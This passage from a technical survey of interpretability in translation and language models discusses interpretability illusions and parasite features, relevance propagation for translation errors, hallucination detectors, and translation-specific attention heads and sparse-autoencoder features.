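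Suppose the base input is $x$ = 1 and the source input is $x$ = 5, and a researcher replaces the base state's component along the diagonal between the first two neurons with the source's. The base state (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output matches the source's $x$ because the replacement turns the difference between the inputs in the disconnected first neuron into activity in the dormant second neuron. This match could be mistaken for evidence that the diagonal stores $x$.

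Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and argue that it should be common in the feed-forward layers of transformers, where many directions have no effect on later computation. In GPT-2, they used distributed alignment search to find a direction in such a layer that seemed to encode the order of two names, although earlier manual analysis had indicated that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They consider the vector that passes between layers a safer place to search. They found a direction for the same information there and confirmed that direction's role by examining the components around it.

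Wu and colleagues objected to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues' test removes the part of a direction that the next weights ignore. If swapping along the rest has much less effect, the direction counts as an illusion. Even the third neuron in the toy network fails this test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights ignore, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only along the second part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains. Wu and colleagues consider such overlaps with ignored directions ordinary facts about the geometry of hidden states.

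Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. In the feed-forward layers, the interchange intervention accuracy was between 0% and 4.2%, although the model solved 91.6% of the examples. They interpreted this low accuracy as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the swap reduced the model's preference for the right name.

The criticism of the test is convincing, since a test that rejects the working neuron cannot reliably identify illusions. But it does not make the diagonal a good description of how the network normally computes its output, because the dormant neuron is zero for every input. This hardly matters to researchers who only want to control the output, but it matters a great deal to those who want to know how the network chooses a verb.

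### How gender can seem to control the verb

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of the problem. Its thought experiment adds one neuron to a language model that handles English agreement correctly. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but it has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. It continues both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" with *is*.

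Suppose the first coordinate is this gender neuron and the second is a direction the model uses to choose the verb, with *are* chosen when the value is above zero. The man's state could be (−1, −0.5) and the woman's (1, −0.5). A rotation can pick out the diagonal halfway between the axes. Replacing the man's value along this diagonal with the woman's changes his state to (0, 0.5), and the model now chooses *are*. Someone looking only at the outputs could conclude that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

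The paper calls this a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates two groups of sentences, with a steering direction, which changes the output, although the model does not connect the two. Makelov and colleagues' illusions are a special case, since the steering direction in a parasite feature need not be dormant and the discriminative direction may serve some other purpose in the model. Solinsky and Pakhomov's feature shows a similar mismatch, since it promoted plural verbs when set by hand but followed the wrong noun in normal runs.

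How easily this happens depends on the class of maps. With a rotation, a swap reads and writes along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a difference. In the example, it can raise the second coordinate by at most 1, which would not be enough if that coordinate started at −3. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w$$

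With $r$ = (1, 0) and $w$ = (1, 4), the state (−1, −3) becomes (1, 5), and the verb becomes plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can always do this if the two groups of sentences are compact and far enough apart. They proved a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

Real models have no such added neuron, but they have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects. The researchers trained maps to make subject gender control verb number in Pythia-1B. Rotations had some effect, but a slightly larger class of maps, called rotation+linear, worked much better across layers. These maps rotate the whole state and then apply an invertible linear map to two of its coordinates. The researchers swap one of those two coordinates.

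They repeated the experiment with two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation+linear map raised the probability of the intended verb form relative to the other by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, the factors were about 12 for the rotation+linear map and 13 for the rotation, so rotations may be finding parasite features there too. For comparison, a rotation+linear map for genuine subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B raised the relative probability by a factor of about 74.

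### A carried digit

The agreement experiment misleads no one, since nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. Addition is a more realistic example of how an experiment could mislead. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that it might use a "carry the one" variable. For "the sum of 27 and 64", the variable is 1, since 7 and 4 make 11. For "the sum of 18 and 11", it is 0. If the model uses this variable, swapping the 0 into the first problem should change the answer from 91 to 81.

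The benchmark's authors had not found this variable with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found an apparent match with a rotation+linear map in layer 20. Three further results suggest that it was a parasite feature:

- They could train maps that used the same difference between the problems to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying a digit should change the answer only by 10.
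- When they removed the two coordinates entirely, the model still solved 98.8% of the problems. Removing random pairs of coordinates left 99.1%.
- They moved hidden states to many points in the plane of these two coordinates and recorded the answers. Problems with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. In their normal positions, both groups got unchanged answers.

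The second result is not decisive by itself, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing component. Together, the three results are strong evidence that this subspace does not encode the digit. The model may still represent a carry variable non-linearly.

In another test, maps made the topic of a review control its sentiment. Swapping between sentences about food and entertainment, such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and "The concert was impressive and rewarding", made the target sentiment 37 times more probable relative to the other sentiment. The nouns in the test had not appeared in the map's training data, so testing on new words does not rule out parasite features, even though it exposed the match with untrained models.

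### Checks for an agreement study

Someone who claims to have found the number of the subject in a model's hidden states now needs more than a high intervention accuracy. The experiments above suggest the following checks:

1. Decide which class of alignment maps to allow before the search, and report the results for rotations alongside those for anything more flexible.
2. Repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights, and on a relation that the model certainly does not use, such as gender controlling verb number. The real result should be clearly better than both.
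3. Test the map on nouns and sentence patterns that did not appear in its training, including sentences where the subject is not the first noun.
4. Compare rival algorithms on pairs of sentences where they predict different verbs. "The number of the subject" and "the number of the first noun" make the same predictions for all the sentences about keys and counters.
5. Remove the subspace and see whether agreement suffers more than after the removal of a random subspace of the same size.
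6. Find out which earlier components write to the subspace and which later ones read from it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the order of names.
7. Look at where ordinary sentences lie in the subspace. Those with plural subjects should already be in the region that leads to plural verbs, without any intervention.

Genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B passes the last of these checks. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues mapped the plane their search had found for it, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region for singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region for plural verbs. The direction that separated the sentences could also be the one that changed the verb.

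## Tracing translation errors back to words and training data

An engineer correcting a translation may not need to interpret the hidden states grammatically. It may be enough to know which words led to the mistake, or which training sentences resemble the mistranslated one. Ding and colleagues argued that opaque hidden states make neural systems very difficult to debug, and proposed a way to trace a hidden state back to individual words.

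### Dividing a hidden state among the words

Ding and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, a method designed to calculate how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's decision. In a translation network, the adapted method divides a neuron's value among the source words and the target words produced so far.

Suppose neuron $v$ is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed into it. The share that comes from one of them, $u$, is the weight ratio

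$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

The method ignores any non-linear function that the network applies to the sum. When the network takes the larger of two values, the method gives that value the whole share.

The program starts with the neuron of interest, whose relevance is its own value, and works backwards. Each neuron $u$ collects a share of the relevance of every neuron $z$ that it feeds into:

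$$r_{u \leftarrow v} = \sum_{z} w_{u \to z}\; r_{z \leftarrow v}$$

A word and a hidden state both consist of many neurons, so the relevance of a word to a hidden state is summed over every pair of neurons, one from each.

For example, take two words with one neuron each, with values 1 and 2. They feed two intermediate neurons:

| Neuron | From the first word | From the second word | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
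| $z_1$ | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 4 |
| $z_2$ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 4 |

If the final neuron is $z_1 + 0.5\,z_2$, its value is 6, of which 4 comes from $z_1$ and 2 from $z_2$. The first word gets three quarters of the 4 and one quarter of the 2, or 3.5. The second word gets the remaining 2.5, so the whole value is divided between the two words.

The results are less sensible when inputs nearly cancel. If one input contributes 3 and another −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 30 and −29. If the second input changes to −3.1, the sum becomes −0.1 and the split becomes −30 and 31, so the word that seemed to support the result now seems to oppose it. This can easily happen at the gates of a recurrent network. A gate whose inputs add up to 0.1 is about half open, so it can receive a lot of relevance, which the method then divides by 0.1.

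Summing relevance over neurons is also a problem because the total depends on the choice of axes, just as the meanings of single neurons do. If a word adds 5 to one neuron of a hidden state and subtracts 5 from another, its total relevance is zero, as if it had no influence. An equivalent network could store the second neuron with the opposite sign, with its connections adjusted to match, and produce the same translations, but the word's total relevance would be 10.

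### Five errors in Chinese-to-English translation

Ding and colleagues applied the method to a recurrent network with attention, trained on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. They listed four kinds of error and illustrated each with one sentence.

| Error | What the network wrote | Where attention pointed | What relevance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "in the senate", without "and house" | *zhong*, the untranslated word for "house" | The end-of-sentence marker and "senate" dominated the decision to stop |
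| Repetition | "in the history of the history of the history" | Partly to the wrong words | The preceding English word, "the", was among the most relevant words |
| Unrelated word | "forge ahead", in a sentence about cross-Atlantic relations | *kuadaxiyang* ("cross-Atlantic") | Several source and target words contributed |
| Lost negation | "we will talk about development", where the source says there will be none to speak of | *bu* ("not") | *bu* was again the most relevant word |

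The sentence with the omission also contained an extra word, "democratic". Most of the attention was on the Chinese word for "confidence", but the end-of-sentence marker and the preceding English words had more relevance.

Attention alone would have misled for the omission and the unrelated word, because it pointed to the source word that the network should have translated. Relevance also covers the English words already produced, which attention to the source leaves out. Ding and colleagues concluded that these words are critical and that good translation requires control over both them and the source context.

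The lost negation shows a limit of the method. Both measures pointed to *bu*, but the network still wrote "about" instead of a negative word. A relevance score measures the amount of influence, not which output word that influence favours. Ding and colleagues suggested that the preceding words "will talk" may have determined the choice, but they did not report testing this by changing those words and translating again.

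They also observed that unrelated words are more likely when many context words have high relevance, but gave no counts. An engineer would need to know how often the same pattern occurs with correct words before using it as a warning sign. They did not repair any of the errors, and they left building systems that control relevance to future work. The paper therefore shows how one might form a hypothesis about an error, but not that the hypothesis leads to a correction.

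### What attention explains

Attention weights are a popular explanation because the network already computes them and they fit in a simple grid. Stahlberg's survey, *Neural Machine Translation*, shows such a grid for "history is a great teacher" and its German translation. The weight for *ist* is mostly on "is", although nobody trained the system to match words.

However, a source word's contribution depends on both its weight and the vector that the network multiplies by that weight. If the end-of-sentence marker has a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.07. A noun with a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.6, over eight times as long. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, report that the vectors for final punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker are almost zero.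 In their transformers, the more attention the marker received, the more information came from the English words already produced. Attending to the marker therefore seems to let the network draw less on the source sentence.

Each source vector also mixes information from the whole sentence, as Koehn and Knowles noted. Ferrando and colleagues estimated that in the last encoder layer of a German-to-English transformer, the token at a position supplied only 41% of the contribution at that position.

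Researchers often test whether explanations match source and target words as people would, usually by measuring the alignment error rate, where lower is better. In the fifth of six decoder layers, Ferrando and colleagues got a rate of 47.7% with attention weights and 38.8% with their own measure of contributions. Ferrando (2021), in *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, gives 21% for GIZA++, a statistical alignment tool, on the same language pair.

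But matching human alignments is a questionable goal. Ferrando distinguishes between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. If a network produces a particle by relying on the previous English words, heavy attention to the end-of-sentence marker is a poor alignment but a fairly accurate sign of what happened. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) draws this distinction in its full title, which adds that the weights "largely explain model predictions". So attention can be informative about a network even where it looks wrong. It can also match a sensible alignment when the translation is wrong, as with the lost negation.

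### Finding similar states in the training data

*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) is a debugging tool that helps users interpret hidden states through examples. It stores the states for 50,000 training sentences. When the user selects a state from a new translation, the tool finds the 20 closest stored states and displays the sentences they came from.

In their main case, a network translated *Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird* as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets". It should have said that it gets dark in the streets. The user checks each stage of the translation in turn:

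1. **Encoder.** The states closest to that of *dunkel* ("dark") mostly come from other uses of the word, so the encoder seems to have processed it correctly.
2. **Decoder.** The states closest to those at "gets" and "streets" come from places where the next word is "dark", "darker" or "darkness". The decoder was therefore ready to produce the missing word.
3. **Attention.** After "gets", the weight on *dunkel* is very high.
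4. **Prediction.** The network gives "to" only a slightly higher probability than "dark".
5. **Search.** The program extends a small number of partial translations at a time, a method called beam search. None of those it kept contained "dark".

When the user forces the program to choose "dark" after "gets", it completes the sentence correctly. Strobelt and colleagues concluded that the search was probably too narrow, the same kind of fault as in the Moses example of "it is a small house". They expected a wider search to solve the problem, but the test they describe is forcing the word, which corrects only this sentence.

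The decisive evidence came from the word probabilities and the search tree, which are easy to interpret because programmers defined what they mean. The hidden states helped rule out the encoder and decoder, and the user could read them without grammatical labels. Engineers can therefore debug some translation errors without first mapping hidden states onto linguistic structure.

The same tool showed why an undertrained English-to-German network repeated "in Stuttgart". After the phrase, the decoder returned to almost the same state as before, creating a loop. Forcing the decoder to output a different word avoided the repetition, but Strobelt and colleagues left open how to prevent such loops in general.

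Engineers can also use similar states to find faulty data. The neighbours of *dunkel* included a few odd items, such as *db*, which Strobelt and colleagues suggest could prompt corrections to the training set. But a sentence with a similar state did not necessarily cause the error. To test whether it did, someone would have to remove or correct the suspicious sentences, retrain the network and see whether the translation improved.

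### How much a translation depends on its source

Some errors are so severe that tracing a single word isn't useful. A hallucinated translation, for example, is fluent but detached from the source. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, give the example of a system that writes "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for a sentence about the view from a window. If the network produced this by continuing the English it had already generated, the source words should have contributed little.

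Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this with a different version of relevance propagation. They traced the score of the most probable next word back to all the source tokens and all the target tokens produced so far, and scaled the total to 1:

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1$$

To avoid large positive and negative values, they counted only positive contributions at each step. In the example with inputs of 3 and −2.9, the first input now gets all the relevance. This is stable, but it leaves out evidence against a word. They chose this rule partly because including negative contributions produced patterns that looked unreasonable. That criterion tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

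For the first target word, the source contribution is always 1, because there are no earlier target words. It then falls as the translation gets longer. When Voita and colleagues gave the network the beginning of an unrelated sentence in place of its own translation, the source contribution dropped sharply, even when the unrelated text was only one token long.

They also compared training methods. Normally, a network learns to continue correct human translations, but in use it has to continue its own, which may contain errors. Minimum risk training instead has the network generate several candidates and learn to favour those closest to the human translation. This increased the source contribution, as did replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training. Networks trained on more data also relied more on the source. Earlier work had already found that minimum risk training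 reduces hallucinations, and these measurements help explain why.

The output of an attention layer is a sum of vectors, one for each input token. ALTI+, a method from Ferrando and colleagues, gives the most credit to the token whose vector is closest to the output. Suppose the output is (3, 1), the sum of (2, 1) from one token and (1, 0) from another. If we measure length and distance by adding up absolute values, the output has length 4, and the two vectors are at distances 1 and 3 from it. Subtracting each distance from 4 leaves 3 and 1, so the tokens contribute 75% and 25%. ALTI+ then combines these percentages across the layers.

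Researchers induced hallucinations by inserting an unknown token at the beginning of the translation, and the source sentence's contribution, as measured by ALTI+, fell clearly. The contribution was also lower when a multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than when it translated into French or Spanish. However, ALTI+ leaves out the final step that turns a hidden state into word probabilities, so it cannot explain why one word received a higher probability than another.

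A more direct approach is to disturb the input. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* adds random noise to either the source or the target embeddings and measures how much the output probability varies. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025), which studies sign language video translation, compares hidden states and word probabilities with and without the video. These methods require extra runs of the model but do not need a rule for dividing relevance.

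### Detectors with and without access to the network

Dale and colleagues tested whether such measurements identify hallucinations better than comparing the source with the output does. They used 3,415 German-to-English translations that professionals had annotated, of which 323 were hallucinations.

The table shows precision at 90% recall, which is the share of flagged translations that were hallucinations when each detector's threshold was set to catch 90% of all hallucinations. The first two detectors use the translation network and the other three use separate models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality, LaBSE compares the meanings of two sentences in different languages, and XNLI tests whether each sentence follows from the other.

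| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached ones |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the network gave its translation | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| LaBSE | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 24.1% | 60.4% |

For fully detached translations, source contribution was about as good as the best external detectors and twice as precise as the network's own probability. For hallucinations in general, it was barely useful at this threshold, since flagging every translation would have given a precision of about 9%. Dale and colleagues suggest this is because they averaged source contribution over the whole sentence, which hides a hallucination in one part of it. All these figures would be lower in ordinary use, because the annotated translations came from a pool of 1.8 million and earlier detectors had already flagged them as suspicious.

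Xu, Agrawal and colleagues had more success with internal signals in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023). Their hallucination detector, based on the contributions of individual tokens, outperformed quality estimation and large pretrained classifiers on English–Chinese and German–English translations.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested detectors of translation errors on 18 translation directions in *HalOmi* and found that results for one or two language pairs do not always generalise. They measured how often each detector ranked the worse of two translations as worse, so guessing would score 0.5. The best scores for hallucinations were 0.89 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.79 for those with little, such as Kashmiri and Yoruba. The probability the network gave its own translation was the most consistent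 detector across directions, even though it requires no interpretation of hidden states. A detector based on unusual attention patterns, which had done well on German and English, was close to chance.

Internal methods did better than most external models in languages with little data, where most external models failed, probably because they had seen too little text. The exception was BLASER-QE, an external model that outperformed the internal methods in those languages. The best detector of omissions was a version of ALTI that measures how much the network used each source token. A source word that contributed to nothing in the output is probably missing from the translation. *OTTAWA* (2024) instead uses word alignment to detect omissions and hallucinations, and it uses the same collection of 2,865 translations.

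More recent results also favour training a detector on the source and the output. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes one for Sinhala-to-English translation that scored 0.972, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The network's own probability scored 0.880 and LaBSE 0.882. The best combination of the three signals that the researchers found gave the network's probability a weight of zero.

The detector uses the source, because it flagged only 4.5% of faithful translations when they were paired with their own source but all of them when they were paired with the wrong one. Yet many of the errors were artificial, and a version that received only the English text scored 0.850, so some errors were recognisable without the source. Dale and colleagues had warned that results from artificial errors might not transfer to natural ones. The Sinhala result is strong evidence against relying on the network's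 probability, but it does not show how such a detector would compare with source contributions.

Research on language models in other tasks suggests why internal detectors work only in some cases. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that hidden states reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Detection works best when the output is detached from the input, and poorly when an error comes from the same recall process as a correct answer. This would explain why source contribution identifies fully detached translations so well. It may miss a mistranslated word if the network used the source to produce it.

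*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) studies models that choose software tools. A detector based on internal states caught more errors than methods that compared several outputs, but those methods had higher precision and overall accuracy. The internal detector also needed only one run of the model. *CrossHallu* (2026) points out that most such detectors have been studied mainly in English. This is a particular weakness if they are to be used in translation.

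### Repairs that start from an internal finding

A system can use a detector to correct errors by replacing the translations it flags. Dale and colleagues (2022) generated ten alternatives for each source sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network, then selected one using either source contribution or an external model. Three annotators judged the results for 200 sentences, more than half of which had originally produced hallucinations.

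All the selection methods reduced hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Source contribution did about as well as COMET-QE, and LaBSE did slightly better than both. The share of correct translations rose from 20% to 49% with source contribution, 54% with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE. Source contribution uses the network's inner workings and measurably improved the translations, but an engineer could have done at least as well with an external model. Dale and colleagues reasonably point out that the internal method would still be available for languages without good external models.

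*Finding the Translation Switch* uses sparse autoencoders to identify features that help a language model begin a translation. Amplifying one of them reduced hallucinations, but the researchers considered this too slow for everyday use. Instead, they used the features to choose training data, which gave a benefit that an external quality score alone did not. From 100,000 English–Chinese pairs, they selected translations that scored high on COMET, an automatic measure of quality, but for which the features were least active. They reasoned that the model had not properly recognised these examples as translation tasks.

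The table shows the share of hallucinated translations before and after further training. For the two larger models, the researchers used the features of the small Gemma model to select the data.

| Model | Before | Random data | Highest COMET scores | High COMET scores, low feature activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 19.15% | 3.62% | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Llama 1B | 32.24% | 4.62% | 4.21% | 2.39% |
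| Gemma 9B | 12.50% | 4.21% | 4.97% | 0.60% |
| Llama 8B | 10.00% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.30% |

Selecting data by feature activity gave the lowest hallucination rate for every model except Llama 8B, to which the Gemma features did not transfer. But most of the improvement came from the additional training. For Gemma 2B, training on random data removed about four fifths of the hallucinations. In a test set of about 900 sentences, the difference between 2.12% and 0.90% is about 11 translations. The study also counted empty outputs, refusals and answers in the wrong language as hallucinations, so it mainly concerns models that fail to start the task rather than those that choose a wrong word.

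Bau and colleagues had also changed translations through single neurons, but with too many side effects for a practical repair.

### Debugging without reading hidden states

The same experiments support the opposite view, that engineers can improve a system well enough without knowing which neurons caused its errors. They can write test sentences for a known difficulty, as Isabelle and Cherry did, and check whether more suitable training data removes the errors, as it did for Koehn and Knowles's film subtitle.

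Quality scores let engineers do something similar on a large scale. Engineers can remove poor training examples, choose among candidate translations or decide which ones a human translator should check. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) studies the last of these for translations from Pali, with language models as judges. Such judges make it feasible to assess 3,000 items, but they can be biased towards their own output or that of related models, and their scores can change with the wording of the instructions. The study therefore checks them against 500 items labelled by its author.

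Outside scores also miss some problems. COMET-QE was the worst at detecting fully detached translations in the 2022 comparison, although it was good at choosing between alternatives. Gemma 9B produced slightly more hallucinations when trained on the examples with the highest COMET scores than when trained on random ones. In such cases, information from inside the network can reveal the problem.

Ding and colleagues were right that a neural system has no single rule for an engineer to look up and correct, but "very difficult to debug" is an overstatement. Engineers can debug these systems effectively without examining hidden states, and internal signals have so far helped most with translations severely detached from the source, omissions and models that fail to begin translating. The case for reading hidden states would be stronger if there were documented examples of someone tracing a recurring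 error, such as a lost negation, to a cause inside the network and changing that cause. The change would have to reduce the error in new sentences by more than the same effort spent on tests and training data.

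## Finding and changing the parts of large language models that translate

A large language model uses the same weights to translate, write code and answer questions. To correct its translations by changing its internals, researchers first have to find out whether any part of it is specific to translation. They have searched for such parts among its attention heads and among learned features, and tested them by changing the model while it runs.

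### Separate heads for language and meaning

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a head into two units, one that determines which tokens the head attends to and one that determines what it copies from them. The head adds its output to the vector passed between layers, so researchers can replace one head's contribution and leave the others alone.

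Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, split translation into two subtasks: writing in the right language and preserving the meaning of the source. Their prompts contained no instructions, only five sentences with their translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. They made two faulty versions of these prompts:

- **Wrong language.** They replaced the example translations with correct translations into other languages. A prompt for English to French might contain Japanese, Hindi and Spanish examples, which still show that the answer should mean the same as the source, but not that it should be in French.
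- **Wrong meaning.** They replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language, so the examples still call for French but no longer for a translation.

They then ran a faulty prompt, replaced one head's output with its average output for intact prompts, and measured how much this helped the model predict the correct next token:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{correct token after the replacement}) - \log p(\text{correct token before it})$$

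For example, if the replacement raises the probability from 1% to 20%, $\Delta$ is about 3.0. Heads that score high with wrong-language prompts are "language heads", and those that score high with wrong-meaning prompts are "translation heads".

Earlier studies of this kind mostly translated single words, where the next token is most of the answer. In a whole sentence, many tokens can be predicted from the words already written and hardly depend on the examples. Lasnier and colleagues therefore measured $\Delta$ at the position where the predictions from the intact and faulty prompts differed most. They found similar heads when they used the first token of the translation instead, which makes sense for language heads, since one word is usually enough to identify a language.

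They tested models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on translation between English and ten other languages, in both directions. Their most detailed results are for Gemma-3-12B, which has 12 billion weights. Only 5 to 10 of its heads, about 1%, stood out, and they were largely the same in every direction. The two kinds of head were mostly different, since only 13% of the heads in the top 5% for either subtask were in the top 5% for both. The pattern was less clear in small models. In the Qwen models, almost no head stood out for translation into Swahili, which these models have trouble writing.

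### Switching translation on and off

To test whether these heads are enough to produce a translation, Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no instruction or examples. As the model wrote each token, they steered it by adding the selected heads' average outputs from intact translation prompts to the vector passed between layers. These added outputs are called steering vectors.

With 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads, translations out of English averaged 34.9 BLEU and 4.7 on MetricX, an automatic error score from 0 to 25 where lower is better. The researchers report that this matches or exceeds the model's quality with an ordinary instruction to translate. With five example translations in the prompt, the model averaged 37.5 BLEU and 4.1 on MetricX, but these averages include translation into English, which is usually easier, so the gap for translation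 out of English alone is probably smaller.

Next, they gave the model an ordinary instruction and set the outputs of the selected heads to zero. Disabling 1% of the heads did substantial damage, far more than disabling random heads did.

| Disabled heads | Translating out of English | Translating into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and the output mixes languages | Quality declines gradually, and the output stays in English |
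| Translation heads | Quality declines gradually, with source text repeated or content lost | Quality drops sharply, but the output stays in English |

Without its language heads, the model began one sentence in French and switched to English partway through, writing "un homme appelé Aristarchus said that the Solar System moved". Without its translation heads, it reduced two sentences about the scientific method to one French sentence saying that science aims to understand the world around us. The researchers attribute the difference between the two columns to the large share of English in the training data. The model writes English by default and needs its language heads mainly to write other languages.

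The division between language and meaning is incomplete. Steering with translation heads alone often produced a good translation in the wrong language, such as Chinese instead of French. Steering with language heads alone sometimes produced only "Vrai" ("True"), but in three of the five examples the paper prints, they alone produced a full French translation. The steering vectors for language come from translation prompts, so they may also encode part of the translation task.

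The vectors for meaning hardly depend on the languages involved. Vectors taken from one translation direction worked about as well in another, except when the target language was Wolof, which the models translate badly. The vectors for language resembled each other mainly when they shared a target language. In a smaller Gemma model, the French vector favoured tokens such as *French*, *Québec* and *France*, and the Portuguese one favoured *Brazilian* and *soccer*. The vectors for language therefore partly encode associations with the places where people speak the target language.

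### Features that start a translation

The sparse autoencoder features that *Finding the Translation Switch* used to choose training data came from a search with 98 English–Chinese sentence pairs and Gemma-2-2B, a model tuned to follow instructions:

1. Keep every feature that is active in at least 60% of the prompts at one of three places: the last token of the source sentence, the name of the target language, or the end of the prompt. This left 1,004 candidates.
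2. Force each candidate to a high value and record how the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden state changes.
3. Within each layer, find the main direction of these changes, and keep only the features whose own changes align with it almost perfectly (a score above 0.95). This left 45.

Because an autoencoder's decoder adds up fixed directions, changing one feature moves the reconstruction along the same line in every sentence. So the last step, which the paper presents as a test of whether a feature has a consistent effect in different contexts, can only show which features in a layer point the same way. Some of the 45 features may therefore be near-duplicates produced by feature splitting.

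The interventions are better evidence. Zeroing the well-aligned features in layer 25 raised the share of hallucinated translations by 48 percentage points, while zeroing poorly aligned ones had almost no effect. Another intervention doubled the value of a single feature during translation from English into four languages.

| Target language | COMET: unchanged | Feature in layer 12 doubled | Feature in layer 13 doubled | Hallucinations: unchanged | Feature in layer 12 doubled | Feature in layer 13 doubled |
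|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 73.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 19.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Japanese | 44.8 | 47.6 | 48.0 | 30.8% | 17.9% | 20.4% |
| Russian | 54.4 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 29.5% | 16.4% | 19.3% |
| Arabic | 40.5 | 42.0 | 42.4 | 42.5% | 29.5% | 32.8% |

Both features came from the English–Chinese search, but they also helped with the other three languages. They seem to work by making the model name the task. Doubling a feature made the model write phrases such as "Translation:" more often. For Arabic, the rate rose from 46.4% to 77.1%. Without the change, the model sometimes chatted with the user, expanded on the topic or continued the English text, all of which the study counts as hallucinations.

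There is no sign that the features improve a translation already under way. Doubling the layer 12 feature reduced hallucinations in Chinese by 8.7 percentage points and raised the average COMET score by 4.4. If each sentence that was no longer a hallucination gained about 50 points, which is plausible when a translation replaces an unrelated reply, those sentences would account for the whole improvement.

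### Tracing features from layer to layer

A sparse autoencoder describes the contents of one hidden state but not how the network computes the next. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward network instead. It receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but through a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. If $h_\ell$ is the input to the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$, the features $z_\ell$ and the imitated output $\hat{m}_k$ of layer $k$ are

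$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) \qquad \hat{m}_k = \sum_{\ell \le k} D_{\ell \to k}\, z_\ell + c_k$$

where $D_{\ell \to k}$ contains the directions that the features of layer $\ell$ add to layer $k$. Training reduces the difference between the imitated and real outputs and penalises active features.

Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the predicted word. They hold the attention weights for the prompt fixed when calculating these contributions, so the graph can show that information about a noun reached the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head selected that noun.

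Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, applied the method to small language models that they had trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million weights, and the share of English in their training text ranged from 20% to 90%. For each feature, the researchers calculated $p_l$, the share of its activity that occurred in language $l$, and from this a multilingual score:

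$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature scores 1 if it is equally active in all five languages, 0.43 if it is equally active in only two, and 0 if it is active in only one.

Average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. A model trained only on the four languages other than English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Models with only four layers did not show it, so some depth may be necessary.

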